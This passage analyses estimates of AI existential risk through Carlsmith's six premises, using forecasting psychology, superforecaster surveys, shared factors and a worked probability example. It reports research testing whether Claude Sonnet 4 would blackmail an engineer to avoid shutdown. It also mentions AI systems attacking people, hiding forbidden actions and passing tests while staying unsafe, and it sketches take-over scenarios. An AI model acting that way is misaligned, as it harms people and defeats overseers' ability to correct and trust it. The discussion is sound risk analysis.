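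When people directly judge the probability that several events will all happen, they often overestimate it. Maya Bar-Hillel, in *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. Their choices showed that they judged the probability of a series to be close to that of its parts, so they overestimated the chance that all the events would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), report that most people would rather bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that is 90 percent red, replacing the marble each time, than on drawing red once from a bag that is half red, even though the first bet wins 48 percent of the time and the second wins 50 percent.

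The tendency to overestimate the probability of conjunctions is robust. In *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* (1981), Ruth Beyth-Marom studied it with repeated and one-off events, with and without causal links, and concluded that people use several strategies to judge conjunctions. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (2013), Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny gave participants more experience with the component events. The participants' estimates then followed the true probabilities more closely but were still too high.

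These findings are evidence against the objection that multiplying gives totals that are too low. When the product of a person's credences is lower than their gut estimate, the gut estimate may be the one that is wrong. But the experiments used marbles drawn with replacement, so the draws were independent, while the premises about AI are linked. The experiments do not show whether people also overestimate a conjunction whose parts strongly support one another.

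Tversky and Eldar Shafir found another weakness of undivided judgement in 1992. They asked students to imagine that they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. Among those told to imagine that they had passed, 54 percent would buy it, as would 57 percent of those told to imagine that they had failed. When the result was still unknown, only 32 percent would buy it, and 61 percent would pay five dollars to put off the decision until they knew, even though most students would buy it whether they had passed or failed. *Quantum phenomenology of conjunction fallacy* (2011) relates similar experiments by the same psychologists to the law of total probability, by which an unconditional probability is the weighted average of the conditional ones. The students did not think through each case until they were told to suppose it, and a list of conditional premises forces people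 to think through each case. However, the experiment measured choices, not credences.

Zhao, Shah and Osherson (2009), in *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability*, showed people brief scenes made up of shapes and asked them to estimate probabilities about the scenes. The conditional probabilities that people stated directly did not match well with the ratio of their other two estimates, P(A and B) / P(B). They were closer to P(A and B) / [P(A and B) + P(not-A and B)]. The two formulas give the same answer for a consistent person, but real people's estimates of P(A and B) and P(not-A and B) need not add up to their estimate of P(B). A third experiment tested both formulas on future events.

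*Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) gives an example of how large the mismatch can be. After reading about an overcast November day in Seattle, 150 people judged how likely various kinds of weather were. The median answer was 21 percent for rain, 18 percent for rain with the temperature staying below 38°F, and 12 percent for the temperature staying below 38°F if it rains. The first two answers imply that the third should be 86 percent. Multiplying 21 percent by 12 percent gives 2.5 percent for cold rain, about a seventh of the 18 percent people gave when asked directly.

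The Seattle answers look like a small example of the multiple-stage fallacy, in which a conditional credence that is far too low makes the product too low. But the direct answer of 18 percent is also wrong, because the median for cold weather with or without rain was 14 percent. The size of the effect also seems to depend on the type of problem, and some people may not have read "if it rains" as asking for a conditional probability. The gap between the product and the direct answer shows that people's answers are inconsistent, but not which answers should change.

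Researchers who build AI forecasters face the same problem. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) tests whether a language model's probabilities obey the rules of probability, including the chain rule for three claims. According to *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), inconsistency is the normal result, because users ask a model about each event separately and nothing forces the answers to agree. Adjusting the numbers until they agree can make a good forecast worse while improving a bad one, so the paper proposes also examining the evidence and reasoning behind each number. Someone whose product of conditional credences disagrees with their direct estimate could do the same.

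### Superforecasters on the six premises

The closest thing to a direct test with Carlsmith's own argument comes from Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the forecasting project. In September 2022 it collected answers from 21 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions, ten of whom counted as experts on AI. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer at the time, paid for the work. The forecasters first worked alone, and later could question one another's views on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them. They gave final answers in May 2023.

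| Premise (given all earlier ones) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Median, September 2022 | Median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
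| Overall | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave higher credences than Carlsmith to the first three premises and far lower credences to the rest. Many of their credences were also far from 50 percent. Among the 20 who answered for every premise, 53 of the 120 credences were 10 percent or lower, or 90 percent or higher. One forecaster gave premise 4 a credence of 0.001 percent.

The medians cannot show whether individual forecasters were consistent. Multiplying the six medians from September gives 0.9 percent, three times that month's median overall answer. Multiplying those from May gives 0.2 percent, a fifth of the median overall answer for May. The product of the medians can be higher or lower than the median of the products, so each forecaster's answers have to be compared separately. The next table does this for September. The middle column gives the product of each person's six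 credences, and the last column gives the same person's answer on existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070.

| Superforecaster | Product of the six credences | Answer on catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| AI expert 1 | 0.00001% | 0.000009% |
| AI expert 2 | 0% | 0% |
| AI expert 3 | 7.8% | 7.7% |
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI expert 5 | 0.16% | 0.2% |
| AI expert 6 | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| AI expert 7 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
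| AI expert 8 | 0.000002% | 0.000002% |
| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| AI expert 10 | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 2 | 0.12% | 0.1% |
| Non-expert 3 | 0.01% | less than 1% |
| Non-expert 4 | 0.38% | 0.4% |
| Non-expert 5 | 0.23% | 0.2% |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |
| Non-expert 7 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Non-expert 8 | no answer on premise 3 | well below 0.5% |
| Non-expert 9 | 0.05% | 0.1% |
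| Non-expert 10 | 0.0002% | 20% or around 0% |
| Non-expert 11 | 0.29% | 0.3% |

The two columns measure slightly different things. The product covers only catastrophes in which all six premises are true, while the answer on catastrophe, read literally, also covers those in which at least one is false. A consistent forecaster's answer should therefore be at least as high as the product.

Eighteen forecasters gave two numbers that can be compared, and in twelve cases the numbers agree apart from rounding. Most of the twelve probably got the second number by multiplying, since people don't reach a figure like 0.000009 percent by intuition. We therefore can't tell from their agreement what they would have said if they had never seen the premises.

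Of the other six, five gave a higher probability of catastrophe than the product of their conditional credences, as Yudkowsky and Soares would predict, and one gave a lower probability. Two of the five gaps are small enough to come from other routes to catastrophe or from rounding (2.8 against 5 percent, and 0.05 against 0.1). A third is for AI expert 10, who gave two sets of forecasts for two readings of "strategic awareness". The table averages the two sets, and the product of averages can differ a lot from the average of products.

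AI experts 4 and 9 gave direct estimates of catastrophe that were about 700 and 37 times the products of their credences in the premises. They may have given unconditional credences in the last two premises. Expert 4 gave 5 percent for premise 5, 6 percent for premise 6 and 5 percent for catastrophe, and expert 9 gave 15, 10 and 15 percent, which is roughly what one would expect if they had. If so, their direct estimates are the better guide to what they believed. This is a guess from the numbers alone, but it would mean that even careful forecasters can mistakenly give unconditional credences when the premises state their conditions in full.

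The survey also described the worry about multi-stage estimates to the forecasters and asked whether, and in which direction, the product of their credences differed from the probability they would have given directly. This made them more careful than ordinary readers of an argument, but it also gave them a reason to make the two numbers agree.

In response to Good Judgment's extra questions in May 2023, the median forecast was a 40 percent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. If AGI arrives by then, the median chance that humanity goes extinct or loses most of its potential by 2200 because it has lost control of AGI was 6 percent. Multiplying these gives 2.4 percent, more than double the 1 percent from the six premises. But the two-step figure allows 130 more years for the catastrophe and uses a different definition of advanced AI, so the comparison does not prove that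 the longer list lowered the estimate.

Carlsmith changed his mind only a little in response to the superforecasters. He found their written arguments mostly unpersuasive and was unsure how far to defer to their numbers on such long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He also sees premise 6 as largely a matter of ethics, where forecasting skill counts for less.

### Conditional trees

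A newer line of research asks forecasters for their conditional credences. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters between May 2022 and October 2023. They asked which events would change each person's credence that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, counting any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction. From the interviews they wrote 75 questions with clear rules for deciding the answer. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what their credence in extinction would be if it did or did not happen.

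The researchers scored each question by how much its answer should be expected to move a forecaster, which depends on both the size of the change and the probability of the event. A dramatic event that almost certainly won't happen therefore scores low. The questions from the interviews that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites (p = 0.025). The most informative question, whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and meet an ineffectual response, scored only 6.3 percent of the possible maximum, so these eight people did not expect any single answer to change their minds very much.

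That could mean that the forecasters adjust their probabilities too little when they suppose something is true, as Yudkowsky would say, or that no single event in the list is strong evidence about extinction. The scores don't show which explanation is right. The sample is small, and McCaslin and colleagues describe the task as unusually hard because it combined very low probabilities, distant dates and conditional questions that the forecasters had to answer quickly.

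None of these studies has compared the accuracy of long products and direct estimates on events with known outcomes. Researchers could do this by choosing events that need several steps and resolve within a year or two. They could ask some forecasters for the total and others for each conditional credence, multiply the conditional credences, and see which totals were more accurate. The conditional-trees researchers propose a narrower check. From 2030, when their first questions begin to resolve, they could ask the same forecasters again for their credence in extinction and compare it with what the forecasters had said it would be.

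## Factors that several premises share

A shared factor is one underlying fact that makes several premises likelier or less likely together, as snow did for the traveller's two trains. Candidates in Carlsmith's argument include how hard alignment is, how fast AI capabilities grow, and how competent governments and companies are. Each bears on premises 3, 4 and 5, which concern the difficulty of building safe systems, trillion-dollar damage and the disempowerment of humanity.

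### Alignment difficulty

Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to build capable AI systems that do not seek power in unintended ways. People often treat it as a single unknown quantity. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) reproduces a graph by Chris Olah of Anthropic showing different levels of difficulty that alignment might have. evhub calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones, so good behaviour today does not settle how hard alignment is.

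Premise 3 depends on this quantity most directly. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith tells Soares that he gives some weight to the possibility that alignment is pretty easy. In this scenario, AI systems might "just do what you train them to do", and developers might be able to find training goals that discourage power-seeking even if those goals capture human values imperfectly.

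If premise 3 is true, the problem isn't easy, but its difficulty could still vary widely. "Much harder" covers a problem that careful companies could solve with a few extra years of work, and also one that nobody will solve this century. The harder the problem is, the more likely premises 4 and 5 become.

The difficulty of alignment affects premise 4 because it is the same for all developers. Carlsmith notes that the safety of different groups' systems can therefore be correlated even if the groups never coordinate. If alignment is very hard, systems from many companies will have similar hidden faults, and the damage will add up faster.

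For premise 5, people have to repair what has gone wrong, and they may have only the techniques that already failed. Carlsmith gives the example of developers who penalise a system for lying and so teach it to avoid only the lies they would catch. He also describes an "alignment tax", the extra cost or lost capability of a safe method. If the tax is high, cautious groups will defend themselves with weaker systems than the ones they are trying to stop.

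### Speed of capability growth

Carlsmith uses "take-off" for the transition from AI somewhat more advanced than today's to AI that is far more capable and dangerous. A fast take-off need not break from earlier trends or put any one group far ahead. He does not assume that take-off will be fast, but he thinks its speed affects the risk.

Speed affects premise 3 because it sets how long researchers have. Carlsmith expects them to have years to work with systems close enough to the dangerous kind to give useful data, with increasing help from AI tools. Soares expects them to have to finish the job after the first team has a sufficiently capable system and before anybody deploys one. He says that alignment need not be "of herculean difficulty" for humanity to fail, only too hard to solve in that short period. On his view, a moderately difficult alignment problem could make premise 3 true in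 a fast world but not in a slow one.

Fast growth in AI capabilities could also make alignment easier. *Alignment is not solved* points out that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, took on more and more alignment research over 2025, including writing almost all of the research code. The essay argues that if humans could work out how to align a superintelligence, so could an automated researcher at the human level. Growing capabilities would then help with alignment, though perhaps not in time to prevent the danger.

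Premise 4 becomes more likely when the world is changing quickly, because tests then predict a system's behaviour less reliably. A company can test a system only in situations the company has thought of, and the system may gain new knowledge and abilities once it is in use.

Speed has its largest effect on premise 5. According to Carlsmith, rapid growth leaves less time to take corrective measures and causes more upheaval in general. It also makes a lead of a few months a larger advantage, and the leader might be an AI system that is already out of control.

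Soares goes further and thinks few systems will ever be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. A million hours of a six-year-old's work might be useless for some task, while a million hours of a 14-year-old's work is not. Developers who have spent years moving from rat-level to monkey-level ability might then pass the important threshold in a weekend. If so, any AI that makes premise 4 true also makes premise 5 true, so the credence in premise 5 given premise 4 should be close to 100 percent. Carlsmith replied to this point that he was thinking of tying premise 5 more closely to premise 4.

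### Competence of governments and companies

Premise 3 depends partly on competence, because its wording requires the dangerous systems to look attractive to deploy. A careless company finds more systems attractive, so the premise is more likely to be true at the same level of technical difficulty. Soares suspects that much of his disagreement with Carlsmith about premise 3 comes from that clause.

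He expects the final stage of AI development to resemble the military absurdity of *Catch-22* more than the dutiful soldiering of *Saving Private Ryan*. In one of his scenarios, a team finds its system drawing up plans to kill all humans and retrains it until the plans stop appearing. In another, a team deploys a system it knows to be unsafe because a foreign state already has a copy and is using it recklessly. Carlsmith finds the second scenario easy to imagine but doubts the first, because he thinks the head of an AI company who read such plans would react much more strongly.

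For premise 4, the number of groups able to build these systems matters as much as their average care. Carlsmith expects some groups to be overconfident about their own systems and others to accept more risk for profit or power. This pressures cautious groups to cut corners to avoid falling behind, which is why he calls competition a key risk factor. He adds that drug companies also compete without a collapse in safety, probably because regulation and legal liability enforce minimum standards.

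Premise 5 depends on how people respond to problems once they can see them. Carlsmith gives climate change as a discouraging example. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, the issue reached the highest levels of government in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet emissions remained a growing problem when he wrote in 2021.

However, Carlsmith tells Soares that some kinds of incompetence reduce the risk from AI. People may be suspicious of strange new technology, as they were of cloning, or overreact to small incidents, as with nuclear power and self-driving cars. Someone who reads that governments handle technology badly should therefore ask whether governments tend to be too lax or too strict before changing any credences.

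### Links in the world and links through evidence

Each of these three facts separately affects several premises. Premises can also be linked through evidence alone. If someone's general outlook predicts a series of events and the first few happen, that is evidence for the outlook, so its later predictions deserve more credence. This holds even if the events don't influence one another or have a common cause.

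Suppose, for example, that an investor bets against the market price of Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday, for unrelated reasons, and loses each time. By Thursday the investor should hesitate to bet against the price of Boeing. Although the three losses give no information about aircraft, they suggest that market prices are more accurate than the investor's own estimates.

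Soares appeals to both kinds of link. He holds that if the world has passed one or two surprising stages on a list, "some underlying force" is probably carrying it through the others. That force could be a fact about the world, such as Trump's popularity in Silver's forecast. Soares adds that the future usually surprises people. If it follows the first stages that somebody named in advance, whatever process produced the list "was probably onto something", and there is less reason to be very uncertain about the later stages.

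Carlsmith agrees and suggests what the force might be. His main candidates are a fast or concentrated take-off, general incompetence in society, and Eliezer Yudkowsky being "right about stuff in general". He sees little connection in the world itself between how easy alignment is and either when advanced AI arrives or how well society responds. His best candidate for linking these is therefore Yudkowsky being right, which is a link through evidence.

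This reply addresses whether the factors are related to one another, but the premises can be linked even if the factors are not. Alignment could be hard for reasons unrelated to governments, and that difficulty could still make premises 3, 4 and 5 all more likely. Bad government could separately do the same. Carlsmith's point limits how many things go wrong for a single reason. It also concerns "absolute" difficulty, and an early arrival date leaves less time to solve the technical problem without making it any harder.

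Learning that a premise is true can also link factors that were previously unrelated. If AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage, very hard alignment would explain it, and so would reckless companies. If an inquiry then found that the companies had been careful, hard alignment would become the more likely explanation. Once the damage is known, evidence against one factor raises the probability of the other. Anyone who judges premise 5 on the supposition that premise 4 is true should allow for this link rather than assume the worst about both factors.

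A correct prediction supports a forecaster's other premises only to the extent that it was distinctive. Carlsmith concedes that even his prediction about the lottery, the lightning and the shark would earn some trust if the lottery win came true, since one should then suspect whoever made it of "spooky foresight". Premises 1 and 2 are far less surprising to get right than a lottery win. In May 2023, the superforecasters in the Good Judgment survey gave them 80 and 90 percent, not far from the 85 and 100 percent that Soares gave. Both premises are nearly true by now, but even their full truth would do little to favour his outlook over theirs.

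Premise 4 would be a much better test. Soares gave it 95 percent and the superforecasters' median was 25 percent, so he considered it almost four times as likely. If it came true, people who had been unsure which of the two to believe should move a long way towards Soares, and that alone should raise their credence in premise 5.

Carlsmith thinks that a well-formulated argument makes such factors separate premises. If Trump's chance of nomination depended on his skill as a campaigner, a forecaster should ask directly how likely he was to be a good campaigner, then allow for the chance that he won without being one. For AI, he suggests focusing on factors such as arrival dates, take-off and competence, while assigning some probability to catastrophe even if each factor turns out well.

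He also offers a two-step argument based only on evidence. The first premise is that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. The second is that Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are right about the risk they assign to that event. This makes the link explicit, but the answer then depends on how far to trust a few people, which a reader may find harder to judge than any of the six premises.

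### When an early failure prevents a later one

Some links work in the opposite direction. Alignment difficulty makes accidents more likely if people deploy the systems, but it can also discourage them from deploying. Carlsmith observes that if engineers could not build planes that reliably stay in the air, there would be few flights, and few crashes after the first ones. Similarly, if it is hard to give house-cleaning robots the right goals, profitable robots should be scarce long before robots kill many cats. Premise 3 already accounts for part of this effect, because it requires dangerous systems to look attractive despite their faults.

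Soares and Carlsmith argue most about one opposing link, the response to a disaster. Carlsmith uses "warning shots" to mean misbehaviour that people notice and correct in fairly weak systems. He thinks a frightening failure could lead to recalls, new laws, international agreements or even worldwide bans. Nuclear accidents, for example, helped cut the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, possibly by too much.

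Soares answers with the coronavirus pandemic, which he calls a $10 trillion warning shot about biological risks. He predicts that the world will still fail to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. A handful of academics support this research, whereas large businesses support AI. Carlsmith finds this example "fairly compelling", but points to the strong reactions to the much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island.

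Carlsmith puts the cost of Chernobyl at about $770 billion, a little below the threshold in premise 4, and the pandemic's cost to the United States alone at about $16 trillion. Yet Chernobyl led to the stronger controls, so the size of the damage is a poor guide to the response. It probably matters more whether people can see a clear culprit and whether they can do without the technology. A rogue AI looks more like Chernobyl in having a clear culprit, but giving up the technology may be harder than in either earlier case.

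The form of the damage also matters. Carlsmith imagines an AI that crashes the financial system and tries to kill everyone with a biological weapon. In his example, people stop it only after 50 million deaths, by turning off the internet. He expects this to cause an extreme backlash, with research bans and threats to bomb large computing centres. Soares agrees that such an event might be enough, but thinks it very unlikely that an AI would be capable of exactly that much harm. Premise 4 counts the total damage from all such systems, so it does not require anything so dramatic. Thousands of thefts and frauds over 20 years could add up to a trillion dollars without any one event for governments to react to.

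Warnings may also become rarer as the danger grows. Carlsmith points out that more capable systems will be better at predicting which attempts to gain power would fail, so they will make fewer failed attempts even if nobody has fixed their goals. People could take the lack of warnings as a sign that they had solved the problem.

The speed of AI development determines how much protection the opposing link gives. If governments have ten years between the first serious failure and a system capable of taking over, they may treat the damage in premise 4 as a warning and learn from it. If they have a month, the damage is only a sign that worse is on the way. A person's credence in premise 5 given premise 4 should average over both cases, but someone who thinks mainly of nuclear power or mainly of a sudden take-off will leave one of them out.

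### Correlations among Carlsmith's reviewers

Twelve people reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave their own credences. A 2023 blog post looked for links between the premises by calculating how these credences correlate across reviewers. A positive correlation between two premises means that reviewers who gave one a high credence tended to do the same for the other.

The post left out an anonymous reviewer who had given no figure for premise 3, so the sample was 11 people. One of them, Soares, had given combined figures for groups of premises, which had to be spread over the six premises. If one divides his figures evenly, 13 of the 15 correlations between pairs of premises are positive. If the 15 correlations were independent and each were as likely to be negative as positive, 13 or more would be positive about once in 270 tries.

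The correlations are not independent, as the post's author admits, because they all come from the same 11 reviewers. One reviewer with extreme views can move many of them at once. The author thought the result illustrated the idea but told readers to put almost no trust in it.

The problem shows up clearly in premises 3 to 5. Ten reviewers gave a separate credence for each. One of them, Thorstad, gave by far the lowest figures, 0.1 percent for premise 3 and 0.5 percent for premise 5. The table gives the correlations with and without his credences. Like the post, it uses log-odds, a scale that spreads out credences close to 0 or 100 percent.

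| Pair of premises | All ten reviewers | Without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 0.27 | −0.10 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.35 | 0.14 |

Only the correlation between premises 3 and 5 remains large without him, and nine people are too few to estimate its size well. The post's author also singled out that pair, and suggested that people who expect sudden jumps in many areas of life will expect alignment methods to break down suddenly and an AI to gain power suddenly. The shared factor would then be the speed of capability growth, but some other attitude could produce the same correlation.

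Even a reliable correlation would describe how people differ, which need not reflect how one person's credences are related. Suppose that Ann gives 20 percent to each of two premises and Bob gives 80 percent to each. Across the two people, the credences are perfectly correlated. But each may believe the premises are independent, so that learning the first is true would leave Ann at 20 percent on the second and Bob at 80. Ann may be more cautious than Bob, or may have read "much harder" more strictly.

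The beans can also be completely linked for each person when there is no correlation between people's credences to measure. Everyone who knows how the jar was filled gives each bean a 1/3 chance of being blue, so their credences do not vary.

The reviewers' figures are also conditional on the earlier premises. A reviewer who properly assumed those premises were true would already have accounted for the links between premises, and could still give higher or lower figures than the other reviewers for every premise.

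If a reader thinks either Ann or Bob could be right, learning that the first premise is true should make the reader trust Bob more, and so raise the reader's credence in the second premise. This evidential link comes from the reader's uncertainty about which reviewer is right. Ann and Bob have no such link in their own credences unless each takes the other's view seriously.

### How far alignment training carries over

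A single piece of news can bear on several premises. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) reports how far training that improves a model's behaviour in one kind of situation also improves it in others. The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, and tested it in fictional situations where it could reach a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down.

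Initial training on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests, all showing the AI behaving well, reduced the model's rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also showed the AI explaining its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. But training on situations like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits.

A different set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice, did better with about a 28th of the data. The AI itself has no temptation to resist in these examples. Training on them improved the test scores as much as the best of the direct methods and did best overall on the audits. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about AIs behaving admirably, cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent.

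The results bear on premise 3 because they suggest that developers can train models to behave well in situations the developers did not foresee, which would narrow the gap in difficulty between building safe systems and building dangerous ones. The first experiments suggest the opposite. A model trained on the test can score well and remain unsafe elsewhere, and its high score makes it look attractive to deploy.

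For premise 4, the situations that matter are those a system meets only after people start to use it. Premise 5 depends largely on what happens when a company responds to a failure by retraining the system on the cases that went wrong. The correction works if the system applies what it learned to new cases, but otherwise the company has removed the visible symptom and made the fault harder to find, a risk that Kutasov and colleagues point out.

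Other work from the company is less encouraging. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on documents they had trained on beforehand. Developers can use this to steer a model, but it also means they cannot predict a model's values from its alignment training alone. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic increasingly needs to look inside its models to anticipate how training will shape their alignment. By December 2026, the unwanted behaviour of Claude and other systems had included computer attacks on real people and organisations, and attempts to hide forbidden actions.

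Someone who takes the May results as good news should lower their credence in premise 3 but, as with GPT-4o's answer about curing cancer, should be less reassured about premise 4. If safe systems turn out to be much harder to build, the most likely reason, given these results, is that the training worked on models like Claude Sonnet 4 but stopped working on more capable ones. Years of good results would by then have made companies confident, and they might deploy the later models with less caution than if the training had never worked.

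## How a shared factor changes the product

News about alignment training can change three of Carlsmith's credences at once, because premises 3, 4 and 5 all depend on how hard alignment is. Whether such a link changes the product depends on whether a person multiplies conditional or unconditional credences.

### The average of the products

Suppose that a shared factor has only a few possible values, such as "alignment is hard" and "alignment is easy". Suppose also that the premises are independent once the factor is settled, so that someone who already knows that alignment is hard learns nothing about premise 5 from hearing that premise 4 is true. Within each case, this person can simply multiply the probabilities of the premises. The total is the average of these products, with each case weighted by the person's credence in it. For premises A, B and C and a factor with possible values f:

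P(A and B and C) = Σ P(f) × P(A | f) × P(B | f) × P(C | f)

Σ adds up the terms for every value of f. The unconditional product instead averages each premise's probability over the factor first and then multiplies the averages, which loses the information that the premises tend to be true in the same worlds.

The formula can give the wrong answer if the premises are not independent within each case. Suppose the traveller with two trains makes 100 journeys. Her first train is late on all 12 of the snowy ones, and she misses 2 of those connections. On the other 88 journeys it is late 18 times, and she misses 15 connections. The formula gives 12% × 100% × 2/12 plus 88% × 18/88 × 15/88, or about 5 percent, for the chance that her first train is late and she misses the connection, but the right answer is 15 percent. The two events are not independent even when she knows whether it snowed, because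 a late first train can make her miss the connection in any weather. She therefore has to use the chain rule within each value of the factor.

### Why the average is higher

Suppose one can rank the values of the factor, say from easy alignment to hard, and every premise is at least as likely in a harder world as in an easier one. Then the average of the products is never lower than the product of the averages. The result goes back to the nineteenth-century mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev, and Jakubowski (2020) gives a short proof in *A complement to the Chebyshev integral inequality*.

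For two premises, let a(f) and b(f) be their probabilities when the factor has the value f. Pick two values of the factor, f and g, independently of each other, each with the probability one's credences assign to it. If f is the harder world, then a(f) − a(g) and b(f) − b(g) are both zero or positive. If g is the harder world, both are zero or negative. Their product is therefore never negative:

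(a(f) − a(g)) × (b(f) − b(g)) ≥ 0

Multiplying out the brackets gives a(f)b(f) + a(g)b(g) − a(f)b(g) − a(g)b(f). The first two terms each average to the average of the products. Because f and g are independent, a(f)b(g) and a(g)b(f) each average to the product of the averages. So twice the average of the products minus twice the product of the averages is at least zero, which gives the inequality.

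Jakubowski adds that the two sides are equal only if one of the premises has the same probability whatever the factor turns out to be. The inequality extends to a third premise because, if a and b both rise with the factor, so does their product, and one can apply the inequality again to that product and the third premise. Zucca (2007), in *An inequality for correlated measurable functions*, proves a version for any number of functions, which also covers factors whose values have no natural order.

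If the shared factor makes one premise more likely and the other less likely, the inequality reverses, and the product of the unconditional credences is too high. *When Is the Gini Loading More Prudent?* (2026) states this reversal as a lemma. Carlsmith's house-cleaning robots could be an example, since very hard alignment would make people less likely to want to use the robots but make accidents more likely if they did. If there are three or more premises and the factor makes some more likely and others less likely, the inequality gives no general answer.

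### An invented example with Carlsmith's numbers

The probabilities in this example are invented to reproduce Carlsmith's credences of 40, 65 and 40 percent for premises 3, 4 and 5. He never stated them himself. Someone who grants premises 1 and 2 has a credence of 1/3 that alignment is hard and 2/3 that it is easy. "Unconditional" here means granting premises 1 and 2 without supposing any of premises 3 to 5.

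| | If alignment is hard | If alignment is easy | Unconditional credence | Credence given the earlier premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise 3 | 90% | 15% | 40% | 40% |
| Premise 4 | 80% | 20% | 40% | 65% |
| Premise 5 | 42.5% | 10% | 20.8% | 40% |
| Product | 30.6% | 0.3% | 3.3% | 10.4% |

Read literally, premise 5 can be true only if premise 4 is, so the two could not be independent within a case. In the example, premise 4 therefore means that people would fail to prevent trillion-dollar damage from dangerous systems, and premise 5 means that they would fail to stop such damage from spreading. Each of these claims could be true or false whether or not the other premises are true.

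The last column is easiest to follow with 3,000 imagined worlds, 1,000 with hard alignment and 2,000 with easy alignment. Premise 3 is true in 900 of the hard worlds and 300 of the easy ones, which is 1,200 worlds, or 40 percent of the total. Hard worlds are a third of all the worlds but three quarters of those where premise 3 is true.

Premise 4 is then true in 80 percent of the 900 hard worlds and 20 percent of the 300 easy ones. That leaves 720 hard worlds and 60 easy ones, a total of 780, which is 65 percent of the original 1,200. Hard worlds make up 92 percent of these 780. Premise 5 is true in 42.5 percent of the 720 hard worlds and 10 percent of the 60 easy ones. That leaves 306 hard worlds and 6 easy ones, a total of 312, which is 40 percent of the 780.

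So all three premises are true in 312 of the 3,000 worlds, or 10.4 percent, and 98 percent of those 312 worlds are hard. Multiplying 10.4 percent by Carlsmith's credences for the other three premises (65, 80 and 95 percent) gives 5.1 percent, his original total. A third of the hard column's product (30.6 percent) plus two thirds of the easy column's (0.3 percent) also gives 10.4 percent.

Multiplying the unconditional credences of 40, 40 and 20.8 percent gives 3.3 percent for the three premises and 1.6 percent for the whole argument, less than a third of the correct figure. This calculation keeps the person's credence in hard alignment at 33 percent throughout. A correct calculation raises that credence to 75 percent after premise 3 and to 92 percent after premise 4.

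Someone who updates too little will get a total between the two. If they raise their credence in hard alignment only to 50 percent after premise 3 and to 60 percent after premise 4, they will give 50 percent to premise 4 and 29.5 percent to premise 5, for a total of 2.9 percent. The first update matters most here. Someone who correctly goes to 75 percent after premise 3 but forgets to update on premise 4 will still reach 4.4 percent.

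Two people can therefore disagree about whether the link raises the total because one holds the unconditional credences fixed and the other holds the conditional ones fixed. If they agree on the unconditional credences, the one who sees the link should get 5.1 percent and the one who thinks the premises are independent should get 1.6 percent. If they agree on the conditional credences, both get 5.1 percent, whatever they think about alignment difficulty. Correct conditional credences already include the link, so adjusting for it again would count it twice. The lower total comes from multiplying unconditional credences instead.

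For the same reason, Carlsmith's credences do not show how strongly he thinks the premises are linked. Someone who thinks premises 3, 4 and 5 are independent could also give them 40, 65 and 40 percent. This person's unconditional credence in premise 4 would be 65 percent, compared with 40 percent for the person in the example, and would not change if they learned that alignment is easy.

Unconditional credences alone don't determine the total. With credences of 40, 40 and 20.8 percent, the three premises might never all be true together, or premise 5 might be true only when the other two are. The probability that all three are true could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 20.8 percent, and the total for Carlsmith's argument anywhere from 0 to 10.3 percent. Assuming independence gives a total of 1.6 percent, which needs as much justification as any other value in this range.

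### Common-cause failure in reactors

Nuclear engineers have dealt with the same problem for half a century. A reactor has several copies of important safety equipment so one can fail without harm. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, define a common-cause failure as an event in which a shared cause produces several failures, and explain that this can defeat the purpose of having spare equipment. They trace the first guidance on modelling these failures to the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, an early attempt to calculate the probability of a reactor accident.

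The simplest method is the beta-factor model. Beta is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting all copies of it, such as a flood or a mistake that a maintenance crew repeats on each one. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021) gives beta a range of 2 to 20 percent for failures within one safety system and 0.02 to 2 percent for failures across a whole plant.

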